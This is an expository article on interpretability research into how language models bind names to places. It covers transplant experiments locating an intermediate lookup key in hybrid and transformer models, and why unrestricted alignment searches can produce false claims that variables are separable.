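Suppose that in a short story, Alice has a ball and is in the garden. When asked where the ball is, a language model has to work out "Alice", which the question doesn't mention, and then use that name to find "garden". In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) traced this intermediate answer through twelve models by copying a state from one story into another, where Alice is somewhere else. The models kept working because the researchers replaced states instead of emptying them. Their test builds on earlier experiments about how a model keeps one character's facts apart from another's.

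### Tags that pair names with places

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) told a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked for each person's city. They proposed that the model attaches an abstract tag, a *binding ID*, to every name and country. In their account, Alice and France share one tag, Bob and Thailand share another, and the model finds Bob's city by looking for the country whose tag matches his.

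If this is right, the activations at a country's token hold only the country and its tag, so replacing them with activations from another story should change only where one person lives. Feng and Steinhardt call this *factorizability*. When they replaced France's activations with those of the first country in another story, the model's answers put Alice in the new country and kept Bob in Bangkok.

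Their second prediction was *position independence*. They gradually swapped the positions that attention assigns to the two names' activations. The answers hardly changed, so the tag moves with the activations.

The simplest way to attach a tag is to add it. The activations for country a in pair k would then be

f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the country and b(k) the tag. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples. They then exchanged the tags by adding this difference at one token and subtracting it at the other. The table gives accuracy measured against the original story.

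| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| On the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| On the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| On both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging the countries' tags made the model place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris, although the names and countries stayed the same. Adding random vectors of the same size had no effect. The transplants had changed a country without changing its tag, so the word and the tag can be changed separately in this model. The table also contains an interaction that no change of scale could remove. Exchanging the names' tags makes the answers wrong if the countries' tags are untouched but corrects them if the countries' tags have also been exchanged, because the answers depend on whether the tags match.

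The same tags work in different tasks. With three people and no tags, accuracy on the questions about capitals was 30 per cent, about the same as guessing. Tags estimated from sentences about fruit raised it to 80 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for tags from the capitals task.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception in a multiple-choice task, where a 13-billion-parameter model had to track which letter labelled "Positive" and which labelled "Negative". Copying only the activations at the last two tokens of each option switched the letters almost every time, even though those tokens had the same text in both prompts. Those activations must have held information about the label itself, not only the option and an abstract tag.

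### Position, name or pointer

The tags may number the pairs in order, as later work reviewed in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) suggests. This is compatible with position independence, because the number would be part of the activations and move with them.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested how well numbering works in longer lists. They used pairs of prompts like these:

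- The recipient's list pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea. The question is what Tim loves.
- The donor's list pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea. The question is what Ann loves.

They copied the residual stream at the donor prompt's last token into the recipient prompt, at the layer just before the model retrieves its answer. Each of three kinds of information in that state would lead to a different answer.

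| What the state carries | Answer from the recipient's list |
|---|---|
| Position: the second pair | jam |
| Name: Ann | ale |
| Pointer to the item itself | pie |

In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, position alone controlled the answer at the start and end of a list of 20 groups. In the middle of the list, position accounted for only about 20 per cent of the answers, and many of the others came from nearby positions. The model relied more on the name and the pointer there.

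The model used one or the other depending on word order. Attention covers only the current and earlier tokens, so when the model processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it can't yet store anything about tea with his name. To answer "Who loves tea?", it therefore needs a pointer to Tim.

The pointer is easy to confuse with a finished answer, because "pie" is also the donor's answer. To distinguish them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used donors whose answer, such as "cod", wasn't in the recipient's list. A transplant at the same layer no longer produced the donor's answer, but a transplant one layer later did. The later transplant shows that the model can answer with a word missing from the list, so the earlier state must have carried a pointer that the model couldn't follow.

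They then modelled each candidate's score as a sum of three terms: a broad bump around the indicated position, a spike at the name's partner, and a spike at the pointer's target. This sum had a similarity of 0.95 to the real model's output, where 1 means identical probabilities. The position term alone had a similarity of 0.44, worse than giving every candidate the same probability (0.50). The terms interacted somewhat, since the name had more influence near the indicated position and less near the pointer's target.

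### Three routes to three different places

Kale and colleagues extended this design to an intermediate answer that the model has to compute. They call it a *key* because the model uses it to look something up. In the donor prompt, the model reads a story of 17 facts and has to say where the ball is. The ball belongs to Alice, who is in the office according to row 14. In the recipient prompt, the model has to say where the pen is, and the right answer is the bedroom. In that prompt's story, Alice is in the garden, Carol is in the hall, and Bob is in the kitchen, with Bob's location given in row 14.

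They copied the donor's whole residual stream at the last token into the recipient at the same layer, and left the recipient's earlier tokens unchanged.

| What the donor's state carries | Place it should favour |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | office |
| The key, Alice | garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | kitchen |
| (Reference: none of the three predicts it) | hall |

In nearly all the recipients, the ball's owner leads to none of these places, so a state that carried only the word "ball" would not produce the result the key predicts.

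Let Δ(c) be the change in the model's score for place c after the transplant. The three effects are

key effect = Δ(garden) − Δ(hall)

row effect = Δ(kitchen) − Δ(hall)

answer effect = Δ(office) − Δ(hall)

Each effect is a change in log-odds. For example, a key effect of 1.13 multiplies the odds of the garden against the hall by e^1.13, or about 3.1. Subtracting the change for the hall removes any effect the transplant has on all the places equally. Garden, kitchen and hall also rotate through the three roles, so a general bias toward the garden can't be mistaken for a key.

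This design needs no learned decomposition, because the stories separate the variables. Distributed alignment search has to find directions for each variable, and a different search might find different ones. Here the experimenter copies the entire state and observes what the model can do with it in the rest of the recipient's run. But the key and the row pointer are always copied together, so the design can show that both affect the answer, but not whether they lie in different directions.

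Kale and colleagues made this transplant at every layer of five hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, two hybrids that combine both within each layer, and five ordinary transformers. They used two tasks, one with arbitrary letter codes and numbers and the other with friends and apartment numbers. The ball and the garden stand in for these. A model had to answer at least 60 per cent of the untouched prompts correctly. One model fell short on the second task, which left 23 depth profiles, each based on 200 generated sets of facts. The prompts are all artificial lists, so the results may not carry over to ordinary prose.

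### What the state carried

They ran three further tests on Nemotron-H-8B and Nemotron-3-Nano from NVIDIA and Granite-H from IBM, all of which alternate the two kinds of layer.

| Test | Nemotron-H | Granite-H | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebinding: key's place ranks first | 86% | 71% | 67% |
| Row mismatch: key's place ranks first | 39% | 35% | 28% |
| Scrubbing: new donor shares only the key | × 3.42 | × 3.18 | × 3.29 |
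| Scrubbing: new donor shares only the answer | × 0.62 | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
| Scrubbing: new donor shares only the row | × 0.47 | × 0.51 | × 0.52 |

In the rebinding test, the researchers moved Alice to different places in the recipient's story but transplanted the same donor state each time. The favoured answer moved with her, so the state didn't encode a fixed place. In the row mismatch test, the donor's row led to someone else's place. Alice's place still ranked first more often than the 14 per cent expected from guessing among seven candidates, but much less often than in the rebinding test.

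*Causal scrubbing* replaces the original donor with one that shares only a chosen property with it. The table gives the factor by which the original key's place gained relative to the recipient's other candidates. Donors that shared only the answer or the row had a different key, so they favoured another person's place, which pushed the factor below 1.

The key therefore had the larger effect in these hybrids, but the row pointer also had some effect. In Nemotron-H the key effect was 1.13 and the row effect was 0.36, and in Granite-H they were 1.07 and 0.25. In Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary transformer, they were 0.86 and 0.87. The relative size of the two effects varies between models, which fits the mixtures that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found.

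### When the key becomes an answer

Nemotron-H has 52 layers, including 24 recurrent layers and four attention layers. As the transplant moved to later layers, its key effect grew until the input to layer 40, the last attention layer. Across that layer, the key effect fell from 1.13 to about −0.6, and the answer effect jumped. A state taken before layer 40 made the recipient look up Alice's place in its own story, while a state taken after layer 40 carried the place from the donor's story.

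In all 23 profiles, the key effect was largest at the input to the layer where the answer effect rose most. Some of this agreement follows from how a lookup works, since a key can't be useful after the last layer that can look it up, but the key effect could have peaked earlier. The two locations matched in all nine model families, compared with about three expected if the largest rise in the answer effect had fallen on a random attention layer within the range where the answer forms.

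How much the key effect fell depended on whether attention layers followed. It disappeared in three hybrids where none followed. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has attention in every layer, it fell by only about a quarter on the letter codes and an eighth on the apartment numbers.

### Readable and usable

A probe could still decode the key after this fall, with 62 to 86 per cent accuracy across the twelve models, compared with 33 per cent for guessing among three keys. So the key can stay in the residual stream long after the model has finished using it. In Nemotron-H, the probe could also decode the key well above chance ten layers before the key effect peaked.

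Kale and colleagues also took the state from just before the last attention layer and inserted it just after that layer. In Nemotron-H and Granite-H, the key effect vanished on both numeric tasks. In Qwen2.5, where more attention followed, it survived. The numbers they inserted were the ones that had worked a layer earlier, so whether a key is usable depends on the layers that still have to run as well as on the state. (A layer never normally receives its predecessor's input, so the shift itself might do some damage, but the result in Qwen2.5 makes this a less likely explanation.)

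Researchers had known about this gap for some time. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two early responses. In one, researchers gave words random labels to see how much of a probe's success came from memorizing words. In the other, Elazar and colleagues removed the direction a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed.

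*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) applies the second idea to small models trained on nested brackets. Probes could decode the nesting depth, a distance, and the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect, while blocking attention to the open bracket ruined performance. However, these are different kinds of intervention, and removing a probe's directions can leave behind the directions the model uses, as Ehrlich and colleagues found for beliefs.

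Even in a successful probe, the parts with the largest weights may not be the ones that most affect the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a true/false probe into SAE features. Features chosen partly by how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases, nearly three times as often as the features that best matched the probe's direction.

A probe that succeeds at every layer, as some may, provides no evidence about location. In Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, one probe was perfect at every layer because the two tasks being compared used different words. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

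A model can also use information that a probe can't clearly read at the token where one would expect it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes stories with two objects, each with its own colours. At one object's token, a probe could read that object's colours only slightly better than the other's, and the difference disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler. The paper's explanation is that the model goes back to the original sentence when a question requires it, instead of storing the pairing of object and colours at the object's token.

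### Do a few layers carry the key?

To find out how the key reaches the attention layer that uses it, Kale and colleagues used two donor prompts that differ only in their key, Alice or Bob. The answer in both is the office, in the same row. In the Alice run, they replaced what selected recurrent layers add to the last token with what those layers add in the Bob run. They then transplanted the resulting state into the recipient prompt, which has Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen.

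They measured how much of Bob's lookup appeared and how much of Alice's remained. Each measure is scaled so that 1 equals the key effect of that donor's own unmodified state. They compared the layers that had raised the key effect most with the same number of nearby recurrent layers that had hardly raised it.

| Model | Layers swapped | Bob's lookup created | Alice's lookup left |
|---|---|---|---|
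| Nemotron-H | Three chosen | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Nemotron-H | Three matched | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Granite-H | Three chosen | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Granite-H | Three matched | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Four chosen | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Four matched | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | One chosen | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | One matched | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The key in Nemotron-H is spread over more recurrent layers than the three chosen ones. The matched layers, which were supposed to be irrelevant, created nearly as much of Bob's lookup as the chosen layers did (0.31), and one of them, layer 37, created more by itself (0.17) than any single chosen layer. Alice's lookup, however, depends more on the three chosen layers than on others.

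The single-layer results also suggest that the chosen layers compensate for one another. Swapping them one at a time removed 0.22, 0.05 and 0.14 of Alice's lookup, a total of 0.41, but swapping all three together removed 0.90. Single-layer tests alone would therefore have badly underestimated these layers' importance. For the matched layers, the separate losses add up to 0.28, the same as the loss from swapping them together.

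In Granite-H, almost all of the effect came from layer 24. Swapping its output alone left 0.18 of Alice's lookup, and the other two chosen layers made no difference. A claim about location is much better supported for this model, although the swap created only a fifth of Bob's lookup.

In all four models, the key and the donor's answer were separable. Swapping the chosen layers' outputs between donors with the same key but different answers preserved 99 to 101 per cent of the lookup. Nobody made the corresponding swap for the key and the row pointer.

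In another control, transplanting the whole state at the input to layer 39 of Nemotron-H gave a key effect of 0.84, about three-quarters of the effect at layer 40. So layer 40 is where the model uses the key, but an experimenter can also find the key at the input to layer 39.

### The heads that look it up

The lookup is more localized. Using separate examples, Kale and colleagues selected eight of the 32 heads in the attention layer where the answer effect rose most. They recorded how the transplant changed these heads' outputs, then made only those changes in an untouched recipient. This reproduced about 100 per cent of the key effect in Nemotron-H, 93 to 96 per cent in Nemotron-3-Nano and 69 to 75 per cent in Granite-H. No random set of eight heads did as well.

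Holding every head in the layer at its original output during the transplant eliminated the key effect in Nemotron-H and Granite-H. Giving the heads their outputs from the donor's run didn't restore it, so the heads were looking up Alice in the recipient's facts rather than passing on what they had retrieved from the donor's.

In Nemotron-3-Nano, more than a third of the effect survived with all the heads held fixed, because a later attention layer could also use the key. The key effect fell at layer 33, rose at recurrent layer 37 and fell again at layer 42. Ablating layer 37 in the intact model could easily miss its contribution, because the original key is still available. Kale and colleagues therefore removed the key before layer 33 and measured the lookup that survived at layer 42. Replacing layer 37's output removed 64 per cent of this surviving lookup, while replacing a nearby layer's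 output removed none.

### Changing a fact after the last attention layer

Results on the numeric tasks suggested that nothing after the last attention layer could use a key. But on a third task, with real objects, owners and places, part of the key effect persisted past that layer in Nemotron-H. Only recurrent layers come after it, so they might be retrieving the place from their own memory.

In most of these hybrids, a recurrent layer updates its memory m and computes its output y at token t as follows:

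mₜ = aₜmₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜᵀ and y = mₜᵀCₜ

Here B is a stored key, x is a stored value, a makes old content fade, and C is the current token's query. Replacing m changes what the layer has stored without changing the query.

Kale and colleagues took memories from two more stories. At the last token of a test story, they installed each story's memories in turn in all the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. The question, the attention cache, the state entering these layers and the recurrent layers' buffers of recent inputs still came from the test story. Villani's transfer couldn't separate those buffers from the matrices.

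| | Test story | Control memory | Exchanged memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | garden | garden | kitchen |
| Bob | kitchen | kitchen | garden |
| Carol | hall | hall | hall |
| Question | Where is the ball? (Alice's) | Where is the cup? (Carol's) | Where is the cup? (Carol's) |

If the recurrent layers look up Alice in the installed memory, the exchanged memory should make the kitchen more likely than the control does. If they only pass on the answer already computed for the source story, both memories should favour the hall. The next table shows how much the exchanged memory multiplied the kitchen's odds, relative to the control.

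| Hybrid | Kitchen against garden | Kitchen against hall |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | × 2.7 | × 2.0 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | × 1.7 | × 1.5 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | × 1.3 | × 1.2 |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | no change | no change |
| Nemotron-H-47B | no change | no change |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | no change | no change |

In four of the seven hybrids, changing a stored fact changed the answer's odds even though attention still had access to the original fact. Retrieval in these models therefore doesn't depend exclusively on attention, whereas Michalak and Abreu had concluded from ablating other hybrids that it does.

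Two controls show that the lookup follows the key. In Nemotron-H, swapping two places irrelevant to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06. Kale and colleagues also rearranged the rows so that Alice's old row held a different place from the one stored with her name. The odds of the place stored with Alice over the one in her old row then rose by a factor of 1.9 in Nemotron-H and 1.4 in Granite-4.0-H-Small. In this memory, the key clearly matters more than the row, although the two had moved together in the last token's state.

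The three negative results are hard to explain by architecture or training alone. RecurrentGemma stores a vector instead of a matrix, so it can't directly look up a value by its key. But the other two models have the same kind of memory as the hybrids that responded. One of them, Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, is the model NVIDIA shrank to make Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, which did respond.

The effect also depends on the kind of fact. In Nemotron-H, it almost vanished when the facts were room numbers instead of places, even when each number was a single token. Spelling the numbers out helped only slightly, so the difference between digits and words doesn't fully explain the drop.

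Exchanging the memory normally rarely changed the model's first choice, because attention had already put the garden well ahead. When Kale and colleagues removed the last attention layer's contribution at the last token, the share of stories in which the kitchen replaced the garden as first choice rose by 22 percentage points in Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points in Nemotron-3-Nano.

Nemotron-H also doesn't need this second lookup very often. Five of its recurrent layers come after the last attention layer, and replacing their outputs with averages lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. Doing the same to five earlier recurrent layers lowered it by 7.6 points. Attention may also have helped pair Alice with the garden in the memories of the five late layers, since each token of the story passes through all four attention layers before reaching them.

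## Why an unrestricted search can find separate variables in almost any network

Kale and colleagues copied whole states and whole layer outputs, so they did not need to search for directions. Distributed alignment search and the method of Saha and colleagues search only among linear maps. Without that restriction, a search can separate almost any two variables in almost any network, so its success is not evidence about how the network works.

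### A lookup table can separate anything

Suppose a network has read a story, and its state h determines both the boat's owner a and its port b. To keep things simple, suppose also that there are finitely many stories, each with its own state, and equally many for every combination of owner and port. Number the states within each combination 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define new coordinates

φ(h) = (a, b, k)

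where k is the state's number. No two states have the same three coordinates, so φ is invertible. To transplant the owner, replace a with the donor's owner a′ and map back. The result, φ⁻¹(a′, b, k), is the state for story number k among those in which a′ owns the boat and it is in port b. If the network answers questions about that story correctly, it names the donor's owner and the recipient's port. The transplant succeeds every time, and so does the corresponding transplant of the port.

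This derivation assumes only that the state determines a and b and that the network can do the task, so it holds even if the states are random patterns with no structure. Practically any network that answers correctly has some decomposition that separates the owner from the port, because the separation comes entirely from φ, which is a lookup table.

A much simpler map can mislead in the same way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a circuit that shows this. The task is to judge whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched. Let p be +1 if the first pair matches and −1 if it doesn't, and let q be the same for the second pair, so the right answer is pq. The circuit has two neurons, n₁ = p and n₂ = pq, and its output copies n₂. No other part of the circuit uses n₁, and no neuron holds q.

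The map (n₁, n₂) → (n₁, n₁n₂) nevertheless gives the coordinates (p, q). If p and q are both +1 in the recipient, transplanting p = −1 changes the coordinates to (−1, 1), and mapping back sets both neurons to −1. The output flips to −1, as it should if only the first pair had changed. An experimenter would conclude that the circuit compares each pair and then combines the results, but the output flipped only because the map changed n₂ along with n₁. As in the product code, no swap along fixed directions could do this.

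### Linear maps can fit by chance

Linear maps are not safe either when there are fewer examples than dimensions. Suppose an experimenter records the 4,096 activations of Llama2-7B at the names of 1,000 cities, and tosses a coin for each city. A direction w that reads off the coin tosses has to satisfy

w · hᵢ = yᵢ  for i = 1, …, 1,000

where hᵢ is the vector for city i and yᵢ is +1 for heads and −1 for tails. That is 1,000 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so unless some city vectors are combinations of others, there are infinitely many solutions.

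A second round of coin tosses gives a second direction. The experimenter can make the two directions perpendicular by adding to each a component at right angles to all 1,000 city vectors, which leaves the readings unchanged. The two variables then have separate axes, even though neither variable has anything to do with the model. On new cities, each axis would be right about half the time.

### Any algorithm fits any network

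Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a far more general result about nonlinear maps. Take any algorithm that solves a task through intermediate variables, and any network that meets five conditions. Then each layer has an invertible map under which transplants change the network's answer exactly as the algorithm predicts. The conditions are:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
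2. No two inputs produce the same state at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has at least one state that would produce it.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that the second holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. In a small trained network, they found no two identical states among 1.28 million inputs. The third can fail in language models because the final layer may be unable to make certain tokens the most likely choice, but this seems rare.

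The proof builds the map by first giving each natural state a list of coordinates, each of which identifies the input on its own. This is always possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Any coordinate can then represent any variable, since each one determines everything about the input.

A transplant mixes coordinates from different inputs, creating combinations that no input produces. The second step sets which state each combination maps back to. By the third condition, every answer has a state that produces it, and because networks are continuous, nearby states produce the same answer. This leaves more than enough unused states for the map to send each combination to one that gives the algorithm's answer. The network contributes little besides being able to produce each answer from some state.

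### What the searches found

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that a search would find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried three kinds of map: whole neurons, linear maps of the kind used in distributed alignment search, and *reversible networks* (neural networks that can run exactly backwards). They scored each map by the share of transplants that gave the answer the algorithm predicted.

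The first experiment used the task about matched and mismatched pairs and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Linear maps scored much lower in the third layer, as in the original experiments with alignment search. When the map was a reversible network of ten layers, the drop disappeared and the scores were close to perfect in every layer. The kind of map therefore affected where the two comparisons appeared to be located. Even when the network had random weights and had learned nothing, the most complex maps scored over 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

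All three kinds of map failed on one algorithm, scoring about 50 per cent. This algorithm copies the first item into a variable and works out everything else from there. The theorem guarantees a map for it too, but the search did not find one. When Sutter and colleagues used only 1,000 training examples, a reversible network fitted more than 99 per cent of them, but with 1.28 million it fitted no more than 55 per cent. The network could memorize a small set but was probably not powerful enough to represent the full map.

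Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm was known. The task was to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each state that two items match. One algorithm works out the two "and" statements and joins them with "or". The other works out "P or R" and joins it to Q with "and". Both always give the same answer. The researchers trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate values in chosen neurons of its second layer, and another to hold the second algorithm's. The table gives approximate percentage scores from the second layer onwards.

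| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Whole neurons or linear map | Reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two "and"s, then "or" | The right one | 100 | 100 |
| Two "and"s, then "or" | The wrong one | 75 | nearly 100 |
| One "or", then "and" | The right one | 100 | 100 |
| One "or", then "and" | The wrong one | 65 | 100 |

The simpler maps identified the right algorithm in both networks. The reversible networks, which are more flexible maps, scored higher but didn't distinguish between the two algorithms. A higher score from a more flexible map can therefore be a worse guide to what the network does.

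The last set of experiments used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences in which Ann and Ben find something and Ben gives it to someone, and had to continue with "Ann". The variable was whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. However, when the map was a reversible network, transplants in the middle layer of randomly initialized models of every size gave the predicted name essentially 100 per cent of the time.

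A model that can't do the task can pass the test because its state still contains the whole sentence. The reversible network had a million training examples from which to learn the task itself. It could then put the model into whatever state produced the right name. (Random models don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so this result goes beyond what the theorem predicts.)

### Which maps should count?

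One response, which Sutter and colleagues themselves recommend, is to allow only linear maps when there is reason to expect linear codes. There often is, because attention and MLP layers both begin by multiplying the state by a matrix, which lets a later layer read in one step any variable that has its own direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard also say they know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that has a nonlinear code. Linear maps work even for the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The circle lies in a plane, so swapping the part of the state in that plane can turn Monday into Thursday.

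Some small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols are an exception. They store each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and use the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. Researchers who search only linear maps could easily fail to separate these variables and conclude that they are coupled.

Restricting the search to linear maps also needs separate justification. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer reversible network used as the map scored almost perfectly from the start. This makes the linear result look more faithful. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't turn it into a formal argument. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the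 task.

Another response is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers had already faced the same problem with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn a variable that the model never computes. One proposal was to measure the information needed to describe both the probe and its errors. A lookup table needs 1,000 bits to store 1,000 arbitrary yes-or-no labels, so if the probe and its errors take far fewer bits to describe, the probe must have found a regularity. This doesn't show whether the regularity belongs to the model or only to the task, and the researchers never agreed on how much complexity a gain in accuracy should justify.

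Comparing the tradeoff across networks is still informative. In the large Pythia model, a reversible network needed about eight layers to score near 100 per cent at all stages of training, but late in training one or two layers were enough, and a linear map came close. Training had made the variable much easier to find. A single score at one level of complexity would not have shown this change.

Testing the map on new data doesn't solve the problem, even though it would expose a lookup table, which fails on anything it hasn't stored. Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences that weren't in the training set, and the reversible networks still scored 100 per cent on random language models. Those sentences used familiar names, though, and new values of the variable are a much harder test than new examples. When the test used entirely new names, no map worked on the random model, while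 on the trained model the reversible network was still perfect and the linear map did reasonably well.

Even that test would not have exposed every false success. In the task with pairs, each item is a list of four random numbers, so almost every test item was new. The maps still scored over 80 per cent on an untrained network. They must have learned something general about comparing two lists, so a map that generalizes may have learned the task rather than how the network does it.

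Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion but deny that it is a disaster. They connect it to an old dispute in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that a system must have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough if the parts can be redrawn freely.

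They think such a network does implement the algorithm, in the minimal sense that someone can use the map to control the network as the algorithm describes. But only some true claims of this kind explain anything. A good explanation should let us predict how the system will respond to untried inputs, or how it will behave after more training. For instance, if a child judges pairs of shapes and pairs of faces by checking whether the two items are the same, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. A child who fails with arrows never had a general variable for "same". An algorithm mapped onto parts that don't reflect how the system works will rarely support such predictions.

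This seems the right standard, although it gives up a good deal. In the circuit with p and pq, the control is real, but the map provides it, and one could control a random network in the same way. The claim that even reversible networks could not learn the maps understates the practical problem. It holds for the algorithm that copies the first item, but in most of the experiments the reversible networks learned their maps very well.

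### Linear swaps through an inactive pathway

A linear map fitted on plenty of data can still mislead. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping a subspace can change the output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. This can happen even in a network with three neurons that has to output x, which is +1 or −1. Neuron 1 holds x but does not affect the output. Neuron 2 is always 0. Neuron 3 also holds x, and the output is 2n₂ + n₃. The experimenter swaps the state along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2.

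| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Donor | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Recipient after the swap | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The output changes to exactly what the donor's x requires, but neuron 3, the only one that normally carries x to the output, hasn't changed. The swap moves the information from neuron 1, which affects nothing, into neuron 2, which never varies in ordinary use. This swap and a swap of neuron 3 both score 100 per cent, so distributed alignment search would not favour neuron 3.

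Testing the parts separately reveals the problem. Swapping neuron 1 alone doesn't affect the output, and neither does swapping neuron 2 alone, because neuron 2 is 0 in the donor too. Swapping neuron 3 alone works.

In a published reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) argued that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace, and that whether they count as illusions depends on how one defines causation. The second point is fair, since the swap does prove that the chosen direction can control the output, but it doesn't follow that the network uses this direction to carry x. The three-neuron example also doesn't show how often a search finds such directions in real models.

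### States that no input produces

After the swap in the table, neuron 1 is 0 and neuron 2 is −1, and neither value ever occurs naturally. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically and experimentally that standard intervention methods often push a network's state outside its natural range.

Ordinary transplants can do this even though every number they insert is natural. Suppose a model stores days on a circle, with the recipient's day at (1, 0) and the donor's at (0, 1). Copying only the first coordinate gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which doesn't represent any day. The crossed design needs no map, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, but it has the same weakness.

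*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) uses Grant and colleagues' distinction between harmless and pernicious departures from natural states. A departure is harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it produces the expected behaviour through a hidden pathway. In the three-neuron example, the change in neuron 1 is harmless and the change in neuron 2 is pernicious, yet both neurons moved the same distance from their nearest natural values, so distance alone can't distinguish the two kinds. Grant and colleagues left open how to tell them apart in general, and in a real network nobody knows beforehand which successes are genuine.

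Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a term to the search that keeps the altered states closer to natural ones, and they report that the interventions remained just as useful for interpretation. This should make hidden pathways less likely, but it doesn't protect against a lookup table. The map φ at the start of this section always returns a state that some real story produces, so the states it returns are at zero distance from natural ones.

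### Controls for a claim of separability

Since each of these errors can survive some of the checks, a claim that two variables are separable should come with several:

| What to report | Error it can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The family of maps, and how many the search tried | Making the map more flexible until it works | A linear swap through an inactive pathway |
| The same search on a network with random weights | A map that has learned the task itself | An inactive pathway that exists only in the trained network |
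| The same search with shuffled labels | Memorized examples, including chance linear fits | A map that has learned the task, since shuffled labels leave it no task to learn |
| Scores on values absent from the search, such as new names | A lookup table, or a map tied to particular names | A map that has learned a general comparison |
| Distance of the altered states from natural ones | Many inactive pathways and impossible combinations | A lookup table that returns natural states |

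Saha and colleagues reported their families of maps and a test with shuffled labels. The *RAVEL* benchmark scored its maps on entities absent from the training data.

A random network isn't always harder to fit than a trained one. In the two smallest Pythia models, reversible networks scored lower after the models were trained than before. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the states of small models become bunched along a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder to reach. A trained network can score below a random one under a powerful map but above it under a linear one, so the experimenter should compare them using several kinds of map. To interpret a distance, such as a shift of 5 units, the experimenter also needs to know how far apart natural states usually are and whether later layers respond to the direction of the shift.
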